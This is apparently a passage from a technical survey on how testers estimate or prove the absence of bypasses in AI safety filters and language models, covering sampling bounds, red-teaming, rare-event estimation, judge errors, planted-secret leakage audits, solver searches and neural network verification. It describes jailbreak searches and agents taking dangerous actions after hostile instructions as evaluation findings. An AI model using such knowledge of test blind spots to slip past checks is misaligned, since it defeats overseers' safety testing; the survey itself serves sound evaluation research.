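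In 2003, finding solutions was much easier than proving that none existed, at least for hard random formulas. *Ten Challenges Redux* (Kautz and Selman, 2003) reports that WalkSAT could solve formulas with around 100,000 variables in about two hours, while a complete solver took around 25 days to prove that a formula with 700 variables had no solution. Kautz and Selman had earlier challenged researchers to design a practical local search that could prove unsatisfiability, and they reported that the challenge "remains wide open".

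### The arithmetic of finding nothing

Independent draws are less clever than local search, but an empty result is easier to interpret. Suppose a fraction p of all draws are bypasses. One draw misses with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all miss with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were large, an empty result would be unlikely. A tester who finds nothing can therefore rule out every value of p that gives an empty result less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound is

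p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 draws without a bypass, the bound is 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such tests would find nothing. This does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.3%. The calculation works for any filter, however complicated, and also applies when testers compare two filters on random inputs and find no disagreement.

But a bound of 0.3% still allows up to 3,000 bypasses a day if a service handles a million similar requests daily. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) considers systems that are right 99.999% of the time, which means ten failures in a million requests. Supporting a claim of that reliability would take about 300,000 draws without a failure.

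Rare combinations are particularly hard to find. Suppose a bypass works only if 20 true-or-false facts each have one particular value. If the tester draws all combinations with equal probability, p is 2⁻²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. The tester needs about 3 × 2²⁰ draws, or 3.1 million, for a 95% chance of finding the bypass. A million draws would miss it about 39% of the time. Testing every combination once would be quicker, since random draws often repeat combinations.

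The same problem is trivial when the formula is available. The bypass formula consists of 20 clauses with one literal each, and a solver settles them all by unit propagation. GSAT starts with about ten wrong values and corrects one per flip, so it needs about ten flips. But if the tester only sees whether the filter passes or blocks each input, local search is no better than guessing, because the score doesn't change until all 20 values are right.

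Real failures also tend to cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* tests language models on school maths problems in which a program can change details such as the numbers. Out of a huge number of possible variations, only a small set consistently caused unusually high failure rates. A uniform sample can easily miss such a set, so the paper's method learns where failures are common and samples more heavily there.

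### Typical requests and adversaries

The 3/n bound applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. Suppose the shop draws 3,000 refunds at random from last year's log and finds no bypass. It can conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.1% of requests like last year's are bypasses. If the shop rarely paid refunds in parts last year, the sample hardly tested the gate's weakness. The bypass rate could rise sharply once the shop makes payment in parts a standard option.

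An adversary is an even bigger problem because they choose their requests. A customer who discovers that the gate allows large refunds in parts can request them that way every time, so their success rate is 100%, whatever the rate in the log. To protect against this customer, the shop needs to know whether a bypass exists and how hard it is to find, and the bound doesn't establish either.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, show how much estimated failure rates can depend on the distribution of prompts. They use the vocabulary of a second language model to turn random numbers into prompts, then estimate how often the model under test writes extremely long or repetitive answers. The estimates varied substantially with the choice of second model because each produced a different distribution of prompts. Eshra and colleagues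 therefore present their probabilities as a controlled way to compare models, not as estimates of how often the failures occur in real use.

Red-teamers usually move away from typical requests to find failures quickly. They find more bypasses this way, but can no longer use the 3/n formula. Anthropic's testers found no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, which the formula would turn into a rate of at most one in 66,000. That number would be meaningless, because the testers chose their attempts instead of drawing them at random. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't establish how often the failure occurs either.

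The testers' skill and resources also affect what they find. In 2025, researchers who adapted their tests to each defence overturned published robustness claims for several language model defences. Feffer and colleagues suggest that every red-teaming exercise should record whether the testers' resources realistically match those of an adversary.

Software testers have another way to estimate what a random search has missed. They sort the results into kinds and count the kinds that appeared exactly once. Dividing this count by the number of tests gives the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will produce a new kind of result. If 10,000 test requests trigger 20 combinations of rules exactly once each, the estimate is 0.2%. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), if no test has exposed an error so far, the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the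 next input will expose one, because an error would itself be a new kind of result.

This estimate also depends on how the search generates its inputs. Many fuzzers, which test software with huge numbers of random or mutated inputs, use earlier results to choose new inputs. *STADS* (2018) warns that this can bias the estimate and investigates the size of the bias.

### Estimating failures that are too rare to sample

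*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular query. It draws answers from a modified model that misbehaves more often, then weights each answer to reflect how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would probably include no harmful ones. However, someone has to build the modified model first, and each estimate covers only one query.

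Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare event by dividing it into a series of more common ones. They rank a first sample of inputs by severity, such as the length of the answer, and keep the worst cases. They then search for more inputs at least as severe, and repeat. Suppose the method keeps the worst tenth in each of three rounds, and half of the final sample exceeds the chosen length. The estimated probability is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in 2,000. The method can work with as few as 200 evaluations, but it needs a graded score like length, because it can't rank inputs that are only marked "passed" or "blocked".

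A third method, from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), extrapolates to many more queries than anyone has tested. A language model can give different answers to the same query, so a query that looks safe after one answer might still produce a bad answer once in 10,000 attempts. The paper calls this rate the query's elicitation probability. The riskiest queries in a small test give some indication of how risky the worst query in a much larger deployment will be.

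To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which increases with p. They assume that the highest scores follow a pattern called a Gumbel tail. The logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ is then roughly a straight line, aψ + b. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the point where the share is 1/n. That point gives the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

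Jones and colleagues tried this on queries that asked Claude models for dangerous information. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is.

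The forecasts depend on several assumptions:

- The test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt their queries to the model.
- The highest scores really do follow a Gumbel tail, and the test is large enough to reach it. Because the line depends on only ten scores, an unusual test set can shift the forecast considerably.
- The tester can measure very small probabilities. This requires either the model's own probabilities for its words or many repeated answers to each query.

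The last requirement rules out a filter like the refund gate, which always makes the same decision about the same request. Every elicitation probability for such a filter is 0 or 1, so a test that finds no bypass gives the method nothing to extrapolate from. Even for language models, Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, but haven't tested this.

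### Random seeds

A directed search can give very different results from one run to the next. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, used the Go-Explore algorithm to test agents based on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations it has reached. It returns to one, preferably one it has rarely visited, tries a variation, and archives the result if it is new.

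Bhatt and colleagues compared two ways of deciding whether a situation was new. One was based only on the names of the tools the agent had used, while the other also included the user's messages and the tools' arguments and outputs. They ran each version for 90 seconds with the same five random seeds. The table lists how many times an automatic detector flagged suspicious behaviour.

| Seed | Tool names only | Full record |
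|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | 1.8 | 4.6 |

The whole difference between the two averages comes from seed 42, and without it both versions average 1.75. A tester who used only that seed would have concluded that the full record was eight times better. A tester who used only seed 123 would have found nothing with either version and might have concluded that the agent was safe.

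Most of the other comparisons in the study used only seed 42, so they could easily be misleading. In one of them, longer runs barely helped, as runs of 20 and 60 seconds produced no findings and a run of 150 seconds produced one. Bhatt and colleagues recommend averaging over several seeds. Their averages seemed to settle after three or four seeds, but they tried only one ordering of the five seeds and advise others to check stability in their own setting.

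A separate experiment without a filter ran up to 100 searches with different seeds. The first 20 or so found four types of attack. The rest found many more attacks, but no new types. There may have been no other types, or this kind of search may have been unable to find them.

### Mistakes by the judge

Bhatt and colleagues also report that 70% to 90% of the detector's findings across their experiments were false positives. They counted a finding as a verified attack only if a hostile instruction led directly to a dangerous action and the action succeeded. In one run that gave the search bonus points for promising behaviour, the detector reported 18 findings, none of which was a verified attack.

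Liu and colleagues found similar problems with a language model as the judge. Suppose a tester tries to get a shop's assistant to do maths homework. The assistant refuses but gives the wrong opening hours, and the judge records a failure even though the tester was looking for a different one. To study such mistakes, Liu and colleagues collected 274 cases in which the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had recorded a failure but its explanation suggested that it might have counted the wrong kind. One of the researchers reviewed them all and confirmed that the system had not broken the targeted policy in any of them.

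A second model, Jev, correctly rejected 223 of the 274. That may partly be because Jev is stricter in general, since it also rejected about a third of the breaks that Opus recorded in the wider set of tests. The 274 cases do not show how common such mistakes are, because Liu and colleagues chose them for looking doubtful, and only one person reviewed them.

The test input can also be invalid. In one task, the generator has to include a specified piece of personal data so that testers can measure whether a detector finds it. If the generator leaves the data out, the detector finds nothing, which looks like a bypass. An earlier language-model check wrongly accepted 13.5% of the texts in which the data was missing. The newer checks that Liu and colleagues compared wrongly accepted between 2.5% and 5%.

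These mistakes matter most when real bypasses are rare. If one request in 10,000 is a bypass and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless results, about 99% of its reports are false. False reports could do more damage when the generator is being trained, because each one rewards it for writing more text of the same kind. Liu and colleagues did not measure the size of this effect.

False reports are easy to correct because a tester can rerun each reported bypass and check the result, but hardly anyone rechecks the results that the judge labelled safe. If the judge recognises only a fraction r of real bypasses, the chance that n draws produce no report is (1 − rp)ⁿ, and the upper bound on p rises from 3/n to 3/(rn). For 1,000 draws, a judge that catches two-thirds of bypasses raises the bound from 0.3% to 0.45%.

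This correction requires a reliable estimate of r, and r can differ widely between types of harm. Feffer and colleagues point out that automated red-teaming often relies on classifiers trained on existing collections of offensive text, which cover only some types of offensive reply. For a type missing from those collections, r could be close to zero, and even a million draws without a report would be weak evidence that the filter blocks it.

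## Experiments that compare sampling with exhaustive or systematic search

Finding no bypasses in a sample puts an upper bound on how common they can be, but it doesn't show how many the tester missed. Measuring that requires a domain small enough to test completely. Feng and Stiller built such domains to study language models that leak secrets. In their experiment, the models themselves learned to refuse and there was no separate safety filter, so a prompt that makes a model leak a secret counts as a bypass.

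### Planted secrets

Feng and Stiller invented 16-character secrets, linked each to a project name, and fine-tuned Qwen3 models to memorise them. They also trained the models to refuse requests for the secrets, starting with direct requests and adding less direct ones in later versions. Two model sizes, three levels of refusal training and eight secrets gave 48 pairs of a secret and a model version.

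The domain for each pair contained 4,096 prompts, one for every combination of eight roles, eight requests, eight output formats and eight kinds of pressure. The models always chose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so their answers did not vary by chance. A program searched each answer for the secret in plain text or in base64, a common encoding. Because Feng and Stiller had every answer on record, they knew exactly which prompts leaked the secret. At least one prompt leaked it in 30 of the 48 pairs.

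They then calculated that an auditor who picks 256 of the 4,096 answers at random would, on average, miss every leak for about 12 of the 30 leaking pairs (41.06%).

A sample of 256 prompts covers one-sixteenth of the domain, so it misses any particular leaking prompt with probability 15/16. If K prompts leak, the chance of missing them all is about (15/16)ᴷ.

| Leaking prompts (K) | Chance that 256 checks miss them all |
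|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 7 | 64% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 46 | 5% |
| 83 | 0.5% |

Thirteen of the 30 pairs had seven or fewer leaking prompts, and these pairs account for most of the expected misses. The average of about 83 leaking prompts per pair (2,485 in total) obscures this, because an audit would almost never miss a pair with 83. For a pair with only one, an auditor would have to check 3,892 prompts, nearly the whole domain, to have a 95% chance of finding it.

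The usual confidence bound is still correct. If 256 checks find no leak, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 46 of the 4,096 prompts leak. But many of the leaking pairs had far fewer than 46 leaking prompts.

Feng and Stiller tested a method that favours prompts similar to those that have already leaked. The method is useful for mapping a known weakness, but it didn't help detect whether there was one. With 256 checks, it found about 28% of a pair's leaking prompts on average, compared with an expected 6% for random selection. But it still missed every leak for about 43% of the pairs, because it has no basis for favouring any prompt until it finds a first leak.

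An evolutionary search that gave higher scores to prompts revealing longer fragments of the secret also missed many secrets. In a larger group of 423 pairs, the average share of secrets it failed to recover fell from 82% after 16 queries per pair to 51% after 256. Some of these models may never have leaked, so Feng and Stiller compared 30 pairs for which they also had complete results. The search failed on 15 of them, but 10 of those 15 did leak on at least one of the 4,096 prompts in the domain.

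One pair showed the opposite pattern. The complete check, run one prompt at a time, found no leak, but the evolutionary search recovered the secret. The search used different kinds of prompts and ran the model differently, and either difference could explain the result. The complete check covered only 4,096 prompts, so a leak outside that set would not contradict its finding.

### When the same prompt gives different answers

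Feng and Stiller ran the complete check twice on the same prompts in the same order, once in batches of eight and once with each prompt on its own. The batched run found leaks for 31 of the 48 pairs and the single-prompt run for 30, and the runs disagreed on only one pair. In the batched run, exactly one prompt leaked for that pair, and it didn't leak when the model processed it alone. This was the pair whose secret the evolutionary search recovered.

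The two runs found almost the same number of leaking prompts, 2,489 and 2,485, but disagreed about 342 individual prompts. The original models, which had never seen the secrets, leaked nothing in either run, but about a third of their answers still changed between runs. One likely cause is rounding. Hardware can add numbers in a different order when it processes prompts together, and a tiny difference in the result can change which token scores highest. Feng and Stiller did not isolate the cause.

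Repeating the single-prompt run in the same order and on the same devices reproduced every answer exactly. An exhaustive result can therefore be repeatable and still not apply to a service that groups its customers' requests into batches. Anyone who claims a domain contains no leaks needs to state how the model was run as well as which prompts it received. A learned filter could have the same problem with inputs whose scores are near its blocking threshold, whereas a rule that compares a refund with 500 euros gives the same result in any batch.

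The complete checks used only two models and one training run for each level of refusal training. Feng and Stiller also didn't test whether the models that never leaked still contained the secrets, so some may have lost them instead of learning to withhold them.

### A solver and a sampler on fraud rules

No published study appears to have run both a solver and a stochastic search on the same AI safety filter with the same specification and domain. The closest substitute is *SAT-BO* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compared several ways of finding electronic payment transactions that get past 30 hand-written rules.

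Their formulas encode only part of a bypass. A formula is true if no rule rejects the transaction, which corresponds to ¬Blocked(x), but nothing in it corresponds to Forbidden(x), so legitimate transactions can also be solutions. To get closer to real violations, the method changes one field of a past transaction and assumes that the result breaks the company's policy.

In the paper's example, a bank has three customer tiers, which may transfer up to $10,000, $5,000 and $1,000 at a time, but its rules don't check the third tier. The solver finds this gap. The method then proposes a rule that rejects any transfer of up to $10,000 by a third-tier customer, even though the policy allows those customers to transfer up to $1,000. A formula that included the policy would have separated the transfers it allows from those it forbids.

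One of the example's two solutions also describes an amount that is both above $10,000 and at most $5,000, because the formula represents the two limits as unrelated facts, as in the discount example.

The main experiment measured how good the solutions were after 150 seconds of solver time per formula. The formulas had 62 to 1,341 variables. Luo and colleagues gave each variable setting a random weight and added up the weights to simulate the share of transactions that a solution would affect. Most versions also used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to decide where to search next. The table gives average scores as a percentage of a theoretical maximum.

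| Search | Weight spread over many variables | Weight concentrated in a few |
|---|---|---|
| DPLL with added randomness, guided | 87.4 | 99.3 |
| Plain DPLL, guided | 82.1 | 98.5 |
| WalkSAT, guided | 80.1 | 81.8 |
| DPLL with added randomness, unguided | 58.6 | 55.9 |
| Random assignments | 19.6 | 17.3 |

Random assignments did badly mainly because they rarely satisfied the formula. For 23 of the 30 formulas, they produced fewer than ten solutions in 150 seconds, while the DPLL solver could produce at least 30 in one second. WalkSAT did much better than random assignments. When the weight was spread out, it nearly matched plain DPLL, and guidance made a bigger difference than the choice between WalkSAT and DPLL.

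The experiment supports using a solver to find candidates quickly when the rules are explicit. However, a complete search's main advantage is that it can prove the rules leave no gap, and the experiment doesn't test this because Luo and colleagues report no formula without a solution.

Luo and colleagues also tried their method for 15 days in a live payment system. They report a 38.18% improvement in the share of test transactions that got past the rules, compared with choosing random values for the changed field. This figure again includes every transaction the rules allowed, whether or not the policy forbade it.

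### Logical policies explored by random walks

A search can be incomplete even when it starts from a policy translated into logic. *Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes POLARIS, a system that tests whether language models comply with written safety policies. POLARIS first uses a language model to split each policy into single prohibitions and translate them into logical rules. Each rule lists conditions that together count as a violation.

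The system then turns the people, objects and actions in these rules into a network. It merges similar concepts and adds links rated plausible in another language-model step. Random walks through the network pick combinations of concepts, and a language model writes a test request for each combination. For a shop's policy, a walk might connect "customer", "refund" and "expired voucher", even if no single rule mentions all three.

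Lu and colleagues applied this system to 16 policies from nine AI companies and to prohibitions in four Chinese regulations. It generated 28,660 test requests in under five hours for about $70, including at least one for every rule (100% clause coverage).

Testing one request per rule ensures that no rule is forgotten, but it is very weak evidence about the other requests each rule covers. In Feng and Stiller's audits, the policy has a single rule, never to reveal the secret, so the first prompt achieves 100% clause coverage. After 256 prompts, an auditor would still expect to miss the leaks in 41% of the leaking pairs.

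A second coverage measure compares the generated requests with existing collections of test prompts. It counts a prompt as covered if some generated request is close enough in meaning, so the result depends heavily on how close a match must be. For SOS-Bench, a collection of scientific safety tests, coverage was 95% under the loosest definition of a match that Lu and colleagues tried and 9% under the strictest. Neither figure measures how much of the full domain the requests cover.

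Removing the network lowered average coverage across ten collections only slightly, from 94.9% to 93.2% under the loosest definition and from 60.5% to 55.1% under the strictest.

Errors in the translation could also leave parts of a policy untested. A language model rated 92.06% of the logical rules as correct. The lowest rate was 77.78%, for a Chinese regulation on synthetic media. The system uses logical consistency checks to discard malformed rules, but a consistent rule can still misstate the policy.

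POLARIS nevertheless found many failures. Lu and colleagues gave it the same number of queries as an automated red-teaming method that rewards novelty. On one model, Qwen-7B, an automated judge counted 11,150 failures for POLARIS and 2,294 for the other method. Each counted failure is a witness unless the judge misclassified it.

### Searching for one forbidden answer

The studies described so far search for a bad prompt. Two other systems fix the prompt and search a model's possible answers. This search space is also large, because a model that chooses among ten tokens at each step has 10²⁰ possible 20-token answers.

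Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, introduced BOA, which looks for a single answer that a judge classes as forbidden and that the model is reasonably likely to give. It works in two phases:

1. It samples ten complete answers in the ordinary way. If one is forbidden and likely enough, the search stops.
2. Otherwise, it builds a tree of partial answers. It takes the most promising one, adds each permitted next token, and discards any result that is too unlikely. To score what remains, it samples several continuations and averages a judge's ratings. The best-scoring partial answer comes next.

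The second phase is useful because ordinary sampling from a model that usually refuses will keep producing refusals, while the tree search can explore less likely openings.

The likelihood threshold depends on the answer's length, since every extra token makes a particular answer less probable. For an answer of n tokens, the threshold is

τ(n) = ε × Lₙ

where Lₙ is the typical probability of the first n tokens of an answer. Lin and colleagues mostly set ε to 10⁻⁴ and describe this as finding answers that may occur once in 10,000 attempts. That is too generous a reading of the formula. If a typical answer of some length has a probability of one in a million, the threshold is one in ten billion. Ordinary testing would practically never encounter an answer that rare.

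The team tested eight open models on 128 harmful requests, with ten minutes for each request. For Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found forbidden answers to 31 requests, while plain sampling that processed the same number of tokens found them for 15. The advantage was much smaller for Gemma 3 4B, where BOA found them for 44 requests and sampling for 41. BOA's tree search helps most when forbidden answers are rare, since sampling works well when a model gives them readily.

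If BOA finds nothing, it matters whether the search finished or ran out of time. The counts for two models can be calculated from the reported percentages.

| Model | Forbidden answer found | Out of time | Search finished, nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 | 89 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17 | 53 | 58 |

For the smaller model, the search reached a definite negative result for only eight of the 128 requests. The larger model had fewer plausible tokens at each step and gave shorter refusals, so its search tree was smaller.

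Even a finished search can miss answers that meet the threshold for their full length. BOA discards a partial answer as soon as it falls below the threshold for its current length, but the threshold falls as answers get longer. BOA could therefore discard an answer that starts with a few unlikely tokens, even if the rest is predictable enough for the complete answer to meet the threshold.

The threshold also applies to each answer separately. Suppose an assistant that should refuse maths homework could word its solution to a sum in 100,000 ways, each with a probability of one in a million. It would do the homework 10% of the time. A search for answers with a probability above one in 100,000 would find none of these solutions, but a few dozen ordinary samples would almost certainly include at least one.

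Results also change with the settings. For Llama 3.1 8B, lowering ε from 1 to 10⁻⁸ raised the share of requests with a forbidden answer from 12.5% to 31.25%. Choosing tokens from a fixed number of candidates, however unlikely they are, raised the share above 90%. A negative result therefore applies only to the model, prompt, threshold and token selection method tested.

### Bounding the probability of all forbidden answers

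*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) adds up the probabilities of many answers instead of looking for a single likely one. It builds a tree of partial answers and always expands the most probable one. A program checks whether each complete answer follows a stated rule.

At any point, the model's probability is split among answers that comply, answers that break the rule, and answers that BEAVER hasn't resolved. The probability of compliance is at least the first part and at most one minus the second. Suppose the homework assistant's most likely answer is a refusal, with probability 0.7, and its next most likely is a solved sum, with probability 0.15. Once BEAVER has resolved these two answers, it has established that the assistant complies between 70% and 85% of the time.

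The search stops when every unresolved answer has a probability of at most ε, the tolerance. Stopping earlier gives wider bounds that are still correct. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one partial answer at a time can reach a given tolerance with fewer model runs.

In the BEAVER experiments, a prompt counts as safe if the model complies at least 90% of the time and risky otherwise. It stays undecided if the lower bound on the compliance rate is below 90% and the upper bound is above it. The experiments compare BEAVER with a sampler that draws complete answers, looks up the exact probability of each new one, and adds it to the total for compliant or noncompliant answers. The sampler's bounds are also sound, but repeated answers don't tighten them. The table combines the results of five models, each tested on 300 prompts to see whether it writes insecure code.

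| Verdict | BEAVER | Sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 592 | 485 |
| Safe | 214 | 126 |
| Open | 694 | 889 |

The gap was wider in a test for toxic language, where BEAVER classified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky and ran the models less often. Ordinary sampling could still have found those prompts. One of the models, Gemma 3 12B, gave toxic answers at least 68% of the time on average, and at that rate ten draws would almost certainly include several toxic answers. The sampler in the comparison needed so many draws because it had to prove its bounds with certainty rather than with statistical confidence.

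The tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved answer, but thousands of these small probabilities can add up, so it is not a margin of error. In the toxicity test, the search reached its tolerance of 0.001 on all 300 prompts for Qwen2.5 14B, but the average bounds on compliance were 0.4% and 39.4%, which left 39% of the probability unresolved. That 39% includes some branches that BEAVER dropped to save memory. Counting them as unresolved keeps the bounds sound.

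BEAVER can judge a model "safe" even if it breaks the rule up to 10% of the time. To prove that the model never breaks the rule, BEAVER would have to check every possible answer, and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. The tests capped answers at 16 or 32 tokens, which is far shorter than most real answers. The method also needs the model's exact probabilities, so it can only be used on open models or by developers testing their own.

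To extend the results beyond individual prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues randomly sampled 300 prompts from a fixed collection of adversarial contexts and ran BEAVER on each. In a test for leaked email addresses, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the contexts were risky for every model. The calculation for each prompt is sound, but the conclusion about the collection is statistical and doesn't extend to prompts outside it.

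BEAVER could also help test an output filter, though the published tests don't do this. The toxicity test uses a learned classifier, Detoxify, to decide which answers break the rule. If Detoxify were also the filter, the bounds would show how often it blocks an answer, but not how often it lets a toxic one through. To measure bypasses, a tester could instead count only answers that a separate specification forbids and the filter passes. The algorithm would not have to change, because BEAVER accepts any deterministic test of a finished answer, but writing the specification would again be the hard part.

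## Proof methods applied to learned classifiers

BEAVER runs a classifier such as Detoxify on one answer at a time. But a trained classifier is also a formula with fixed weights, which calculates every score through the same series of additions, multiplications and comparisons. A solver can in principle analyse this formula as it would a hand-written rule. For large classifiers this takes too long, and for text it is also hard to specify what the solver should prove.

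### Linear models and decision trees

The simplest learned filter is a linear model, which gives each feature of the input a weight and adds up the weights of the features that are present. Suppose a shop trains one to block homework requests to its assistant. The word "equation" adds 2 to the score, a question mark adds 1, the word "order" subtracts 3, and the filter blocks any request that scores above 0. The specification forbids every request that contains "equation". To find the lowest-scoring forbidden request, a program keeps "equation", adds "order" and leaves out the question mark. The score is 2 − 3 = −1, so the request gets past the filter. No search is necessary, because each feature affects the score independently.

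Decision trees are harder. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and ends at a leaf, which holds a score. A tree ensemble adds up the scores of many trees. Suppose the shop trains a two-tree refund filter that blocks any refund whose total score is above 0.

| Tree | Leaf | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 500 euros | −2 |
| 1 | 500 euros or more, new account | 3 |
| 1 | 500 euros or more, old account | 1 |
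| 2 | Under 300 euros | −3 |
| 2 | 300 euros or more, paid in parts | 0 |
| 2 | 300 euros or more, paid all at once | 1 |

The policy forbids all refunds of 500 euros or more. The first tree gives these refunds at least 1. The second tree's lowest score is −3, but that score applies only to refunds under 300 euros, and forbidden refunds get at least 0 from this tree. The lowest total for a forbidden refund is therefore 1 + 0 = 1, so the filter has no bypass. Using −3 as the second tree's minimum would give a total of −2, wrongly suggesting that a forbidden refund could get through.

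Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, showed how to give a solver this kind of problem. They translate the ensemble into a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers:

- Each question has a variable that equals 1 for yes and 0 for no.
- The answers must be consistent. If a refund is under 300 euros, it is also under 500.
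- Each leaf has a variable. Exactly one leaf per tree equals 1, and it must match the answers.
- The scores of the chosen leaves must add up to the wrong decision.

The solver looks for the smallest change to a given input that reverses the classifier's decision. If it finishes, it has also proved that no smaller change would work.

The search can be slow because there are so many ways to combine leaves from different trees. One ensemble in the experiments had 1,000 trees with up to 16 leaves each, which allows up to 16¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Most are contradictory, and a solver can discard many at once, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every ensemble.

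Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models on images of handwritten 2s and 6s. The two tree ensembles misclassified at most 0.25% of the test images, yet they were the easiest to fool. The team then trained a hardened ensemble on more than 11 million altered images. It resisted changes to a small number of pixels much better than the original, but it was easier to fool when the team measured the size of the changes instead of the number of pixels. The solver was still searching after a day when run on the hardened ensemble, so a model can be hard to analyse and still be fragile.

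### ReLU networks

A neural network calculates weighted sums, passes each through a simple non-linear function, and repeats this over several layers. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Each ReLU is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero. If the state of every ReLU were fixed, the network would be linear, and the standard simplex algorithm could settle the question quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

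*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) postpones most of these case splits. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU function. It corrects these violations one at a time and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repeated corrections have failed.

A tiny network from the paper illustrates the method. It has one input x and two ReLUs, and its output is

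ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

To check whether an input x between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 0.5, Reluplex starts with every variable at zero and raises the output to 0.5. To match, it sets the first ReLU's output to 0.5, then that ReLU's input, then x. The second ReLU now has an input of −0.5 and an output of 0, which is already correct. Reluplex returns SAT with x = 0.5, without splitting any cases.

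Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype system that tells drones how to avoid collisions. One property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours total and timed out on the other four. The proofs took about 1.5 million splits, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of ReLU states in each network, because after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the solver could often determine the rest by calculating bounds. General-purpose solvers did much worse. On eight simpler questions, z3 solved none within four hours each, while Reluplex solved each in at most 93 seconds.

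The solver found genuine violations of another property in 35 of the 36 networks tested. The team later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice, so the specification had been too strict.

### What current verifiers can handle

Modern verifiers usually begin with bounds. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 in the same small network, and the tester wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each ReLU outputs at most 1, so the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it is computed as if both ReLUs could output 1 at once, when only one can be active at a time. The verifier therefore splits the domain. If x is at least 0, the second ReLU outputs 0, and if x is at most 0, the first ReLU outputs 0. The total is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the property. This combination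 of bounds and splits is called branch and bound.

α,β-CROWN, which won a 2025 competition for such tools, works this way and runs on graphics processors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes seven competing tools and 25 sets of test problems. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, combines bounds with the clause learning that SAT solvers use. The collision-avoidance networks from the Reluplex study, with about 13,000 parameters, are now among the smaller test problems.

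The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but parameter count alone is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. Some of the classifier's test problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves the verifier much less to explore than if all 150,528 input values could change. The transformers, which belong to the same family of networks as language models, were far smaller, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers had reduced the number of layers because transformers are so hard to verify. The competition also included a sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters and 30 input numbers. A filter based on a language model with eight billion parameters is about 100,000 times the size of the competition's transformers.

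Even in this competition, some tools relied partly on sampling. NNV first simulates a fixed number of inputs and attempts a proof only if none of them violates the property. SobolBox, which came last, can report UNSAT based on samples and local optimisation, an approach its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". The scoring discouraged guesses, since a correct result earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150.

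### Why text is harder than images

A tester can ask whether any small change to a picture would alter an image classifier's result. If each pixel may change by at most 1/255 of its range, the set of inputs to check is a small box around the original picture. After rounding to valid pixel values, every point in the box is an image, and people would see the same object in all of them.

A proof about an image classifier can cover every input whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a small amount, such as 1/255, but words can't be changed by small numeric amounts. Limiting the number of changed words doesn't solve this, because that number is a poor measure of change in meaning. "Solve this equation for my homework" and "Solve this equation for my invoice" differ by one word, but a homework filter should block only the first. "Solve 3x = 12" and "Which number gives twelve when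 tripled?" ask the same question but share no words. Such a limit would therefore include requests with a different meaning and exclude many with the same meaning.

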